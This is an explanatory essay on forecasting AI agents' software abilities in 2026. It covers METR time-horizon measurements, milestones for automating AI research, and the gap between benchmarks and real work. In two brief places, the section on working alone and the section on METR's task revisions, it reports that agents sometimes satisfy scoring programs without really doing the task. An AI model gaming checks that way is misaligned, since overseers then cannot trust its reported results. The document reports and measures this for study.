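# Will any software task stay beyond AI agents? Forecasting their abilities six to twelve months ahead

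## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Large numbers of programmers began using coding agents in 2025 and early 2026, and forecasters now try to predict, some months ahead, which software tasks agents will be able to complete alone. A software task is a piece of work whose product is code or a working program, stated clearly enough that someone could judge whether it was done. These forecasts matter especially to the companies that build AI models. Much of the work of making a model is writing software, so agents that could do that work might speed up the making of the next model.

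Early in 2026, forecasters could name few concrete software tasks that agents would surely still fail at by the end of the year, yet they thought it unlikely that AI would take over AI research in the same period. Ajeya Cotra (2026) held both views in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post of 5 March on her blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. In January she had listed on her blog five things that AI would probably still be unable to do at the year's end: play a complex new video game as well as a top player, organise a wedding for 100 guests, make a short film that could pass for a festival entry, write a publishable paper for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal from scratch, and create a long, original story game of high quality. Only the story game comes close to being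 a software task, and its hard part is the writing and design, since the code of a text game is simple.

By March, Cotra thought even her more cautious forecasts about software were too low. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks in METR's collection at least once in six attempts. METR estimated that each of the 19 would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra suspected that, for the rest of the year, her colleagues would struggle to write new tasks hard enough to find the agents' limits. She still thought full automation of AI research was unlikely in 2026, with a chance of about 10%, because it would need judgment and creativity, at which models appeared worse than human researchers. But she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she no longer saw "any solid trend we can extrapolate" to show that it would not happen soon. A colleague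 had made that kind of argument in November 2025, when the best agents could manage tasks of about two hours, but less than four months later she thought it was much weaker.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, held a similar pair of views that spring. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he expected that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed at about half of fairly difficult programming tasks that would take a person years, provided the results were easy and cheap to check. He still put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%.

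The two views are compatible if software tasks are only part of AI research, because agents could then master the programming and still stall on the rest. They are also compatible if a forecaster's list of impossible tasks is a poor guide to what agents can do. Agents often handle well the tasks that someone can describe clearly enough to list, and the work they fail at may be hard to describe at all. A short list would then be weak evidence that no task is beyond agents.

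### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is the program around it that gives it tools, memory, instructions and sometimes other agents to work with.

Suppose a shop's website crashes whenever a customer with an accent in their name asks for an invoice. A programmer gives an agent the complaint and access to the code, without saying which file to open or what to try. The model writes a command that searches the code for the invoice function. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model works from. The code it finds accepts only unaccented letters, so the model writes a small test that requests an invoice for a customer called Zoë, and the test crashes just as the website did. The model changes two lines and reruns the test, which now passes. It then runs the project's other tests,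 and one fails because the change has broken the printing of addresses. The model fixes that too and stops when every test passes.

Larger jobs use the same loop with more parts. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described widely used products, including Anthropic's Claude Code, in which one agent supervises several others working in parallel. The scaffold can greatly affect what a given model achieves, so a test result measures the two together.

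A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, consists of real problems that users and developers had reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. When it appeared in late 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved about 2% of them. Clark reports that by the spring of 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models pass most of it, because it no longer shows how able they are. Some of the remaining failures may be due to faults in the test. In ImageNet, an older collection of labelled pictures, about 6% of the labels in the set used for checking are wrong or ambiguous, so a model can't gain those points by getting better at recognizing what the pictures show.

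Clark treats SWE-bench as a reliable sign of general coding skill. That is reasonable for repairs like the invoice bug, where a failing test passes after the fix. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out how much other work lies outside such tests. Benchmark tasks are mostly well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In a workplace, tasks overlap, the goal may shift halfway through, and colleagues can disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. If the shop's customers had complained that the invoices were confusing, the agent would have had no test to run.

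### What AI research consists of

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work companies do to make new models. It begins with ideas for changes, such as to the network design, the data or the training method. Researchers test these ideas in experiments, usually on small models first. Engineers write the code for them, clean the data, find out why runs crash and make the programs use the chips efficiently. The last step is a large training run, which can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks and is too expensive to repeat often.

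Clark argues that much of AI research is software work. In his account, the field mostly advances when people take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, fix what breaks and scale up again. Many of the daily jobs, such as launching an experiment or reading through data, take a person a few hours, which is within the range that agents already handle. Ideas that change the whole field are rare. His examples are the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the mixture of experts, in which only part of a network works on each input. In May, Clark did not think AI could invent such radical ideas, but he doubted that it needed to. He concluded that AI could automate most and perhaps all of AI engineering, but left open how much of research it could also automate.

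The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, divides the work differently. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding, which turns a planned experiment into a working program, from research taste, which covers setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. It treats the computing power available for experiments as a separate limit. If agents wrote code ten times as fast but each experiment still occupied the same chips for a week, a company could run hardly any more experiments than before, so it would have to speed up its research by choosing better ones.

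So an agent that could complete every software task it was given would remove one constraint on AI research but leave at least two others. The remaining constraints would matter less if Clark is right that patient engineering produces most of the progress, because a company could then do well with ordinary ideas.

### Three milestones for automation

Forecasts of automation are hard to compare because forecasters have different events in mind. Cotra warned in a later post on Planned Obsolescence that when the event may be only a few years off, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Three definitions recur in the 2026 debate. The first comes from Cotra's January predictions. The other two come from the AI Futures Project, as worded in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,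 2026).

| Milestone | Work it covers | When a company has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI R&D | All technical work at the leading AI company | Dismissing the whole technical staff would slow progress by less than 25% |
| Automated Coder | Software engineering at an AI company | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work |
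| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research, including the choice of what to study | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |

A scale from the later Planned Obsolescence post helps to place them. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can make some progress in it, however slowly, without people. Farming has never reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow but can't work without one. A sector reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed the work up, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes a computer play worse. The 25% threshold lies somewhat beyond parity.

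Automated Coder is in effect parity for one kind of work. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines it more precisely as requiring AI coders, running on 5% of a project's computing power, to be as productive as the project's human coders would be without AI. A company could meet that standard while its engineers were still better at some programming tasks, and it might well keep employing them. Reaching Automated Coder would therefore not prove that AI agents could do every software task.

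The other thresholds can be far apart. Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year with its staff and its AI together, 40 with the staff alone and 45 with the AI alone. It has passed parity, because losing the AI would reduce its progress more than losing the staff. It is still far from full automation by the 25% test, which requires more than 75 units from the AI alone. If a team of the world's best researchers could make 60 units without AI, the company does not have a Superhuman AI Researcher either.

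Older forecasts need some care because the meanings of their terms have changed more than the names. In 2025 AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a superhuman coder as a system able to do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, only faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a superhuman coder as similar to an Automated Coder but somewhat stronger, so forecast dates for the two are not quite interchangeable. Clark instead asks when an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He sets no minimum pace, which puts his milestone nearer to adequacy.

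In the January post on Planned Obsolescence, even "full" leaves room for human researchers, who set broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, while teams of thousands of agents run the experiments. All these milestones are also hard to test directly, because no company is going to dismiss its staff to find out whether it has reached one. Cotra thought that agents left in charge of AI research would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks, but she added on Planned Obsolescence that this was not entirely obvious, and that nobody would hand research over as soon as it might barely work. Forecasters have to infer the answer from tests, staff surveys and the pace of new models.

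### Why six to twelve months is a special range

A forecast six to twelve months ahead depends largely on what the next few models will be able to do. A forecast for 2030 also has to account for the supply of chips and money and for how much AI will speed up its own development, but these factors have less time to act over the shorter period. Clark lists four main releases from Anthropic between May 2025 and April 2026: Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.5 in November, Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April. On Anthropic's own test of how much a model can speed up a small training program, the average gain rose over those four models from 2.9 times to 16.5, 30 and then 52 times. Because progress over such a short period comes in steps, a forecast can be badly wrong if one release comes a few weeks early or late.

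Some of the models being forecast already exist when the forecast is made. Companies train and test a model before they release it, and their staff may use it in the meantime. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore gives two estimates of how much AI speeds up software research, one for work inside the leading company and one for work with public models. An outsider who forecasts next spring's public models is partly guessing what a few firms already have. People inside those firms can know more, but they also have reasons to be optimistic about their own products.

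Short forecasts can also be checked while the forecaster still remembers the reasoning behind them. On 13 December 2024 Cotra registered predictions for the end of 2025, and a little over a year later she published the results on Planned Obsolescence. She had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The best score there jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she registered her forecast, when OpenAI announced its model o3. She had also predicted that three leading AI companies would bring in $17 billion a year in revenue, far below the actual $30.5 billion, although she suspected that the starting figure she had been given was too low. Her forecasts for 2026 underestimated progress on software, which she could see within two months.

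One year's errors are thus a poor guide to the direction of the next year's, and events can surprise forecasters even within three months. In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the factor was 1.7.

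### Where agents stand in December 2026

That estimate rests on a METR study of Anthropic, which found the company progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, while the commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance at somewhat under one half. METR followed on 20 November with tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that rapid gains continue where a computer can check the result, but that judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of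 AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that records of use inside OpenAI and Google show agents completing much shorter real tasks than the benchmarks suggest. Those records may understate what agents could do, because they depend on what employees choose to hand over. Benchmarks tend to overstate it, because their makers favour tasks that a program can mark.

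## What it means to say that no software task is out of reach

Benchmarks and company records can both be accurate and still seem to conflict, because they bear on different claims. Someone who predicts that no software task will be out of reach of AI agents in a year's time may mean any of these:

- Agents will probably manage each software task that a forecaster can name today.
- Agents will manage most software tasks drawn at random from real work.
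- Agents will manage every software task.

The claim about every task is the strongest. If it is true, agents can also do the tasks that forecasters name and the tasks that offices need, but a single task that agents can't do makes it false. The other two claims can be true even if agents fail at some tasks, and neither implies the other. Agents might do everything on a forecaster's list and still fail at half of an ordinary week's work, because forecasters don't choose tasks by sampling ordinary work.

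The best evidence on typical work comes from inside AI companies. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of assignments to write the software that runs finished models. So the claim about typical work held for only some kinds of work at OpenAI.

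These tasks were not a random sample. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers choose to hand over may explain part of the rise since March, when agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. These choices could raise the success rate, if researchers stop assigning tasks that agents get wrong, or lower it, if they trust agents with harder jobs. In the spring, Greenblatt had tried to allow for this selection on the Redwood Research blog. He judged that on randomly selected jobs inside AI companies, agents could handle tasks only a half to a third as long as those in METR's tests.

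The meaning of "most" also depends on whether one counts tasks or hours of work. Suppose an office has 100 tasks, of which 90 take ten minutes each and ten take 40 hours each. An agent that does only the short ones has done 90% of the tasks but less than 4% of the work, 15 hours out of 415. The difference may be large in practice, because Naam calculates that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

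### From each task to all of them

Suppose a forecaster thinks agents have a 90% chance of doing each of 20 tasks within a year. The forecaster would answer "probably" if asked about any one task, and expects agents to do 18 of the 20. But if the outcomes are independent, the chance that agents do all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

The outcomes are probably not independent. Suppose instead there is an 85% chance of a fast year for AI, in which each task has a 99% chance, and a 15% chance of a slow year, in which each has a 39% chance. The overall chance for each task is still 0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.39 = 0.90. But the chance of all 20 is now 0.85 × 0.99^20 + 0.15 × 0.39^20, or about 70%.

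| Assumption | Chance for each task | Expected number out of 20 | Chance of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | 90% | 18 | 12% |
| Fast year | 99% | 19.8 | 82% |
| Slow year | 39% | 7.8 | almost 0% |
| 85% chance of a fast year, 15% of a slow one | 90% | 18 | 70% |

The correlation represents causes that the tasks share. The same few new models will attempt all 20, so a training run that goes well, or slips past the end of the year, affects every task. Greenblatt expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026 and to get large returns from it. If he was wrong about that, his forecasts for many tasks would be wrong. A forecaster may also have overestimated how far skill on tests carries over to other work, which would make the forecasts for the whole list too optimistic. Other obstacles, such as a program that an agent has to operate by looking at the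 screen, affect only one task.

The 90% figures alone don't determine the chance that all 20 tasks will succeed. If exactly two were bound to fail and nobody knew which, each would still have a 90% chance of success, but the chance of all 20 succeeding would be zero. If all 20 were bound to succeed or fail together, that chance would be 90%. A forecaster also has to estimate how the outcomes depend on one another.

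Even if success is strongly correlated across tasks, a high chance that agents can do every task on a named list does not imply a high chance that they can do every software task. With the same fast and slow years but a list of 200 tasks, the chance that agents do them all falls from 70% to about 11%, because a 1% chance of failure on each task adds up. There are far more than 200 software tasks. Even in a fast year, agents could do all of them only if they had no weaknesses left.

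A forecaster's list of limits has the same problem in reverse. In January, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra listed five things that she thought AI would still be unable to do at the end of the year. She was about 80% sure of each, so she expected to be wrong about one of them.

### What counts as doing a task alone

Two forecasters who disagree about whether agents will be able to do a task may both be right, because they may mean different things by "able". Suppose a small firm wants to move its customer records to a new database. One forecaster predicts that agents will be able to do this within a year, meaning that an agent will pass the tests at least once in six attempts, with an engineer on hand. The other predicts that they won't, meaning that the firm still won't be able to hand over the job in one sentence and trust the result.

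The share of tasks an agent can be said to solve depends heavily on how reliably it must solve them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 long METR tasks (74%) at least once, but Cotra adds in a footnote on Planned Obsolescence that it solved only four (21%) in all six runs.

Extra attempts help less than one might expect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an older model, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, which take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a fair coin toss, six attempts would have produced at least one success on 98% of the tasks. Retrying is also useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked.

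Greenblatt's forecast about programming jobs that take a person years likewise assumed success only half the time. At 90% reliability, he expected the limit to be more like hours or days.

Forecasters also need to set a budget. Greenblatt's estimates are for agents whose computing and experiments cost about as much as a person doing the same work, and Cotra adopted a similar limit for her January forecasts. She thought the limit would seldom matter, because an agent that can do a task can often do it very cheaply. That is less certain for the largest jobs. TechRadar reports that in October a researcher at the 90th percentile of spending at OpenAI used $23,000 worth of agents a day. That fits a human-sized budget only if the agents did the work of many people. Time is less often a problem, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

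How clearly a request is worded also matters. METR gives agents and human testers the same written instructions, with a clear goal that a program can check. It compares the agents with a new hire or a freelancer, who also starts without knowing the history of the work. Real requests are often vaguer. When Naam reworked OpenAI's figures, he adjusted them upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. That is fair if the aim is to measure skill at well-stated tasks. But engineers are also expected to notice when a request is ambiguous and ask what the customer meant, so a stricter standard would count some of these cases as failures.

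Agents said to work "autonomously" may still get a good deal of human help. Greenblatt set agents to work on two software projects that would each take between three and 30 person-years, and he estimated that they did three to 12 months of useful work. He had first spent one to two hours writing guidance on goals, measures and tools. Later he reminded the agents which measures mattered, told them to keep going and had them tidy their code. His help was a tiny share of the labour, but it's hard to know how far the agents would have got without it.

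OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, in ordinary use, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate for such tasks by more than half. A workable rule might let people answer factual questions, such as which currency the firm uses, but count pointing out a mistake or choosing the next step as help.

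Finally, a program can pass its tests without being fit for use. METR finds that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a scoring program marks it. One of Greenblatt's projects seemed to match or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. Agents can also satisfy a scoring program without really doing the task, so METR's staff check for such runs and correct the scores by hand.

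### Hard cases

Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham suggested counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse as an example of a task that looks long but isn't. One reader might need ten hours, but Cotra estimates that a team of 300 could split up the pages and finish in a minute. METR would not call this a ten-hour task, because it counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces. It also isn't a software task, because the product is a number. If the task were to write a program that does the counting, the hard part would be deciding what counts as a mention, such as whether to include the name of Vronsky's mare.

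Cotra also imagines a test of 10,000 easy word problems from primary school. At 30 seconds each, they would take a person 83 hours, but they are still 10,000 short tasks. Anyone who combines them into one task can make it as hard as they like by choosing the pass mark. An agent that gets 99.9% of the problems right will make about ten mistakes, so it easily passes if the pass mark is 99%, but its chance of a perfect score is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. A claim about every software task therefore has to be limited to single, coherent pieces of work, because including such bundles would make it trivially false.

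With a ten-year-old codebase, it can be hard to say what the task is. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, the founder of Scalyr, which made a tool for finding faults in large web services, recalls that dozens of engineers spent about 100 person-years on its system. Fixing one bug in such a system is an ordinary software task, though an agent as good as a new contractor may be much worse at it than a veteran who knows the system. Some of the engineers' most valuable work would have been harder to put in a request. They would look over a month of breakdowns and find one change that prevented a whole class of them. An agent might do that well if asked, but someone would first have to see that it was worth asking for. "Look after this system" becomes a software task only when someone says how to judge the result, for example by setting a limit on breakdowns over the next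 year.

When users don't yet know what they want, an agent has nothing to test its work against. Suppose the staff of a clinic ask for something better than their spreadsheet. Excluding such requests as too vague to be software tasks would make the claim that no task is out of reach easier to satisfy but much less interesting. It is better to judge the result later, for example by checking whether the staff still use the program after three months, although this delays the forecaster's answer. To pass, the agent would have to interview the staff, show them drafts and change course when they change their minds.

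Some software tasks are impossible for people too. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The claim that no software task is out of reach is therefore false if taken literally, and a sensible version covers only tasks that some person or team could do.

That does not make human ability the limit for agents. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the prime numbers that people had failed to prove since 1859. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. This was arguably a software task, because the product is code and the checker can settle whether it is correct, although Claude did not do it entirely alone.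 Ordinary tests also include unclear cases. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that some of METR's tasks were not completed by any human tester, so their lengths are rough estimates.

### When nobody can name an impossible task

Failing to think of a software task that agents will surely fail at is strong evidence that none exists only if such tasks are easy to think of. Suppose a forecaster starts out 80% sure that some task will remain out of reach. If there is no such task, the forecaster's search comes up empty 95% of the time, since the forecaster will occasionally name one by mistake. If there is one, and such tasks are easy to describe, the search comes up empty only 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, an empty search should then lower the forecaster's confidence to 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1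 + 0.2 × 0.95), or about 30%. But if such tasks are hard to describe, so that the search misses them 80% of the time, the same formula gives 77%, barely below the original 80%.

Many of the remaining failures are probably hard to describe. Second Thoughts, written when the best agents managed tasks of about two hours, argues that people notice what AI does more easily than what it doesn't do, and that we lack good words for some of the missing skills because people use them throughout the working day but never write them on a to-do list. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a newsletter essay from a group that studies AI progress, likens relying on benchmarks to searching under a streetlight, where it is easy to see.

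Naming a task also favours the agents, because a forecaster who bets on a task has to say what success would look like. An agent can often use that description to check its own progress, and an AI company can often use it to train models on similar tasks. Forecasters can't list tasks for which they can't yet describe success, even if agents are weakest at those tasks.

Hard tests are scarce because they are expensive. METR (2026) more than doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more in January, but only from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the larger set as nearly saturated. Lee calculates that, at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to try it. Someone who searches existing tests for tasks that agents can't do may find few because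 nobody has paid for harder ones.

Failing to find a task that agents can't do is still some evidence of their ability. Forecasters also preferred easily specified tasks in earlier years, and they had no trouble finding ones that agents failed. As recently as February, Claude Opus 4.6 failed five of METR's 19 long software tasks in every run. As such examples disappear, the claim about named tasks becomes more credible. It still has at least one exception. Newsroom America reports that models failed in November to design a useful test for METR, which is a task anyone can name, though judging the result takes an expert.

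It also matters whether someone names a task in advance or picks out a failure afterwards. Cotra published her January lists before anyone knew the results and set 31 December as the deadline, so neither she nor her critics can choose examples to suit the outcome. A failure picked out later is weak evidence about typical work. If agents succeed at 99.9% of a million tasks, critics still have a thousand failures to choose from. A company's best result from many attempts is weak evidence for the same reason.

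One real counterexample is enough to refute the claim that agents can do every software task, however the critic found it. But a single failed run is not a counterexample, since the next run may succeed. The critic has to show that agents keep failing at something a person could do, despite a good scaffold, clear instructions and a fair budget. Even then, the claim is refuted only for the agents that exist at the time, and a model released a few months later may do the task.

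## Measuring ability by the length of tasks

A list of tasks that agents can't do goes out of date within a few models, so forecasters also need a scale for tracking progress from one model to the next. The best-known scale is the time horizon. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and an agent's ability by the task length at which it would succeed half the time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, because the two hours are the time a skilled person would need.

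Most benchmarks report the percentage of their own tasks that a model solves. That number has little meaning outside the benchmark and can't rise above 100%. Task length, measured in hours, is easier to interpret and has no upper limit. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study from the University of California, Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call this link to a unit outside the benchmark the key idea of the method.

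### From human working times to a curve

METR based its estimates for most of 2026 on Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks. The shortest require little more than a fact that a web search would find. Longer ones require writing a working function or building a classifier, which is a program that sorts items into categories. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's first paper on the subject, describes a task near the upper end of the range, speeding up a Python program by running it on graphics chips, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

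METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR uses only the times of the people who succeed. It combines these times with a geometric mean, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people need 2, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of their times, about 5 hours, while the ordinary average is 7.3. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

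Next, METR tests the agents. Its staff try a new model on a small separate set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures that have nothing to do with its ability. The agent then makes six independent attempts at every task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text it can produce. METR says this should take about a day but usually takes at least one or two weeks, because equipment breaks down and people have to check suspicious successes.

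Agents usually succeed at most short tasks and fewer long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each agent's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight hours to 16. METR fits the curve by choosing the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, because an agent that can do one of them can probably do the others.

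The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Solving the formula for t gives

t = h × 2^(−ln(P/(1−P))/β)

where P/(1−P) is the odds of success. Take an imaginary agent with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3. Halving 12 hours 2.3 times leaves about 2.4 hours.

| Chance of success | Odds | Number of halvings | Length of task |
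|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2.3 | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.7 | 57 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7.7 | 3.6 minutes |

The same agent would also complete some tasks longer than its horizon, with a 23% chance of success on one that takes a person 48 hours.

Real agents can have even flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of only about 0.4.

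### Horizons from 2019 to 2026

In its first time horizon paper, published in March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimated doubling time was 196 days, with a 95% interval from 162 to 223.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could get the points without doing the work. METR then measured 14 models again. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old figures for models from before 2023. But the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024.

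Changing the test alone cut the measured horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line through the points steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A difference of a month or so between two doubling times may therefore be due to the choice of tasks.

METR also replaced the software that runs its agents, which mattered less. On the old tasks, the change raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 but lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. These differences were well within the margins of error.

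The table below shows how the estimates rose. METR published all but the last row in January. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so small differences between the last row and the others mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
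| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the one for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Lee pointed out that the uncertainty interval was too wide to show whether this apparent acceleration was real.

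The estimated doubling time depends a lot on where in the interval the true horizon of Opus 4.6 lies. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes. Opus 4.6 came 14 months later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which is 18 times as long, or 4.2 doublings. That makes one doubling every 3.4 months. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was 4.7 months, and if it was 66 hours, 2.1 months. These rough figures ignore the uncertainty about o1. All three are shorter than the original seven months, so progress had probably sped up since the early years. But the trend since 2023, one doubling every 131 days (4.3 months), lies inside this range, so the result for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that progress had become any faster than that trend.

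In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the model's horizon as roughly 16 hours. At the same time, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The model had therefore reached the top of the scale, and its true horizon could have been much longer. The original plot ended there, and METR's list that summer of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

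### Why a saturated test gives wide intervals

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Once an agent passes nearly all the longest tasks, the estimate depends on only a handful of failures.

Suppose the hardest part of a test is 20 independent tasks of 16 hours each, and β is known to be 0.6. If an agent passes ten of them, its estimated horizon is 16 hours, and one more success would raise the estimate to 20 hours. If it passes 18, its estimated horizon is about 200 hours, and one more success would raise the estimate to 480 hours.

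The margin of error also grows when the agent nearly always succeeds, because each task then provides less information. With n tasks and a success rate of p, the standard error of the horizon, counted in doublings, is about 1/(β√(np(1−p))). The product p(1−p) is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches one.

| Tasks passed out of 20 | Estimated horizon | Approximate 95% interval |
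|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 hours | 6 to 44 hours |
| 14 | 43 hours | 14 to 130 hours |
| 18 | 200 hours | 38 to 1,100 hours |
| 19 | 480 hours | 47 to 4,900 hours |
| 20 | no upper limit | no upper limit |

METR has to estimate β as well, and its tasks vary in length. It finds its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks from the existing ones and refitting the curve. When a draw happens to leave out most of the long tasks that the agent failed, the estimated horizon rises sharply. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above the estimate than below it. The January revision more than doubled the number of long tasks, which cut the upper end for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but within weeks a new model again had an upper end far above its estimate.

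More long tasks would help only if METR also knew how long they take people. In January it had measured human times for five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, down from six of 14 before the revision.

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours for Opus 4.6. The two totals are consistent if METR puts about a dozen tasks at exactly eight hours, which is a natural guess for a day's work. In that case, at most five of the 19 have measured times, and METR relies on estimates for the rest.

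Errors in those estimates affect the newest models most. If people needed only half as long for the longest tasks as METR assumes, the horizon of Opus 4.6 might fall to around six hours, while that of o1, which depends on much shorter tasks, would hardly change. The doubling time between the two models would then rise from 3.4 months to 4.4. The usual margin of error doesn't account for such errors, because it is calculated by resampling the same tasks without changing their estimated times.

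According to Newsroom America, METR's update of 20 November 2026 adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended work, some of which calls for judgment. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks with the results, and an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people, which costs far more for tasks this long.

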